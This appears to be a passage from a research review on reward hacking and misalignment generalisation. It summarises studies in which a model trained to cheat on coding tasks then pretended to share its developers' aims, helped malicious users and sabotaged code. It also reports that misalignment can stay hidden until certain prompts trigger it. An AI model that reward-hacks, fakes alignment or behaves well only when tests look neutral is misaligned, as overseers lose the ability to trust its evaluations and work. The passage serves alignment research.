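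The authors recommend influencing which motivations the model samples. They consider this safer than blocking high-reward actions, because training rewards the model for getting around a block, whereas changing its motivations may not reduce reward at all. They acknowledge that their evidence is only suggestive, since no existing experiment cleanly separates exploring motivations from exploring actions or from related effects.

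In the most relevant experiment, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through synthetic documents or its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also did worse on tests of broader misalignment: it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code when it worked as a programming agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in chats, but the model was still misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent.

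The researchers then tried *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that this kind of cheating is acceptable. The prompt can explain, for example, that exploits help developers find and patch weaknesses in their environments. The model still learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment largely did not appear. Similar hacking earned the same reward but generalised differently because the model learned it in a different context.

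This is good evidence that the reward alone doesn't determine how behaviour generalises. It is weaker evidence about motivations, because the prompts differed between the runs, so the two models learned to act in different situations. Inoculation prompting also doesn't fix the original problem, since the model still exploits the reward.

The effect may depend on putting the permission in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with aligned behaviour, together with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. This training did not inoculate the model against the misalignment that follows from reward hacking.

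*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment until certain contexts trigger it. A model could therefore pass a standard evaluation written in neutral language and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training prompts. Testers would have to vary the prompts to detect this, just as Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin.
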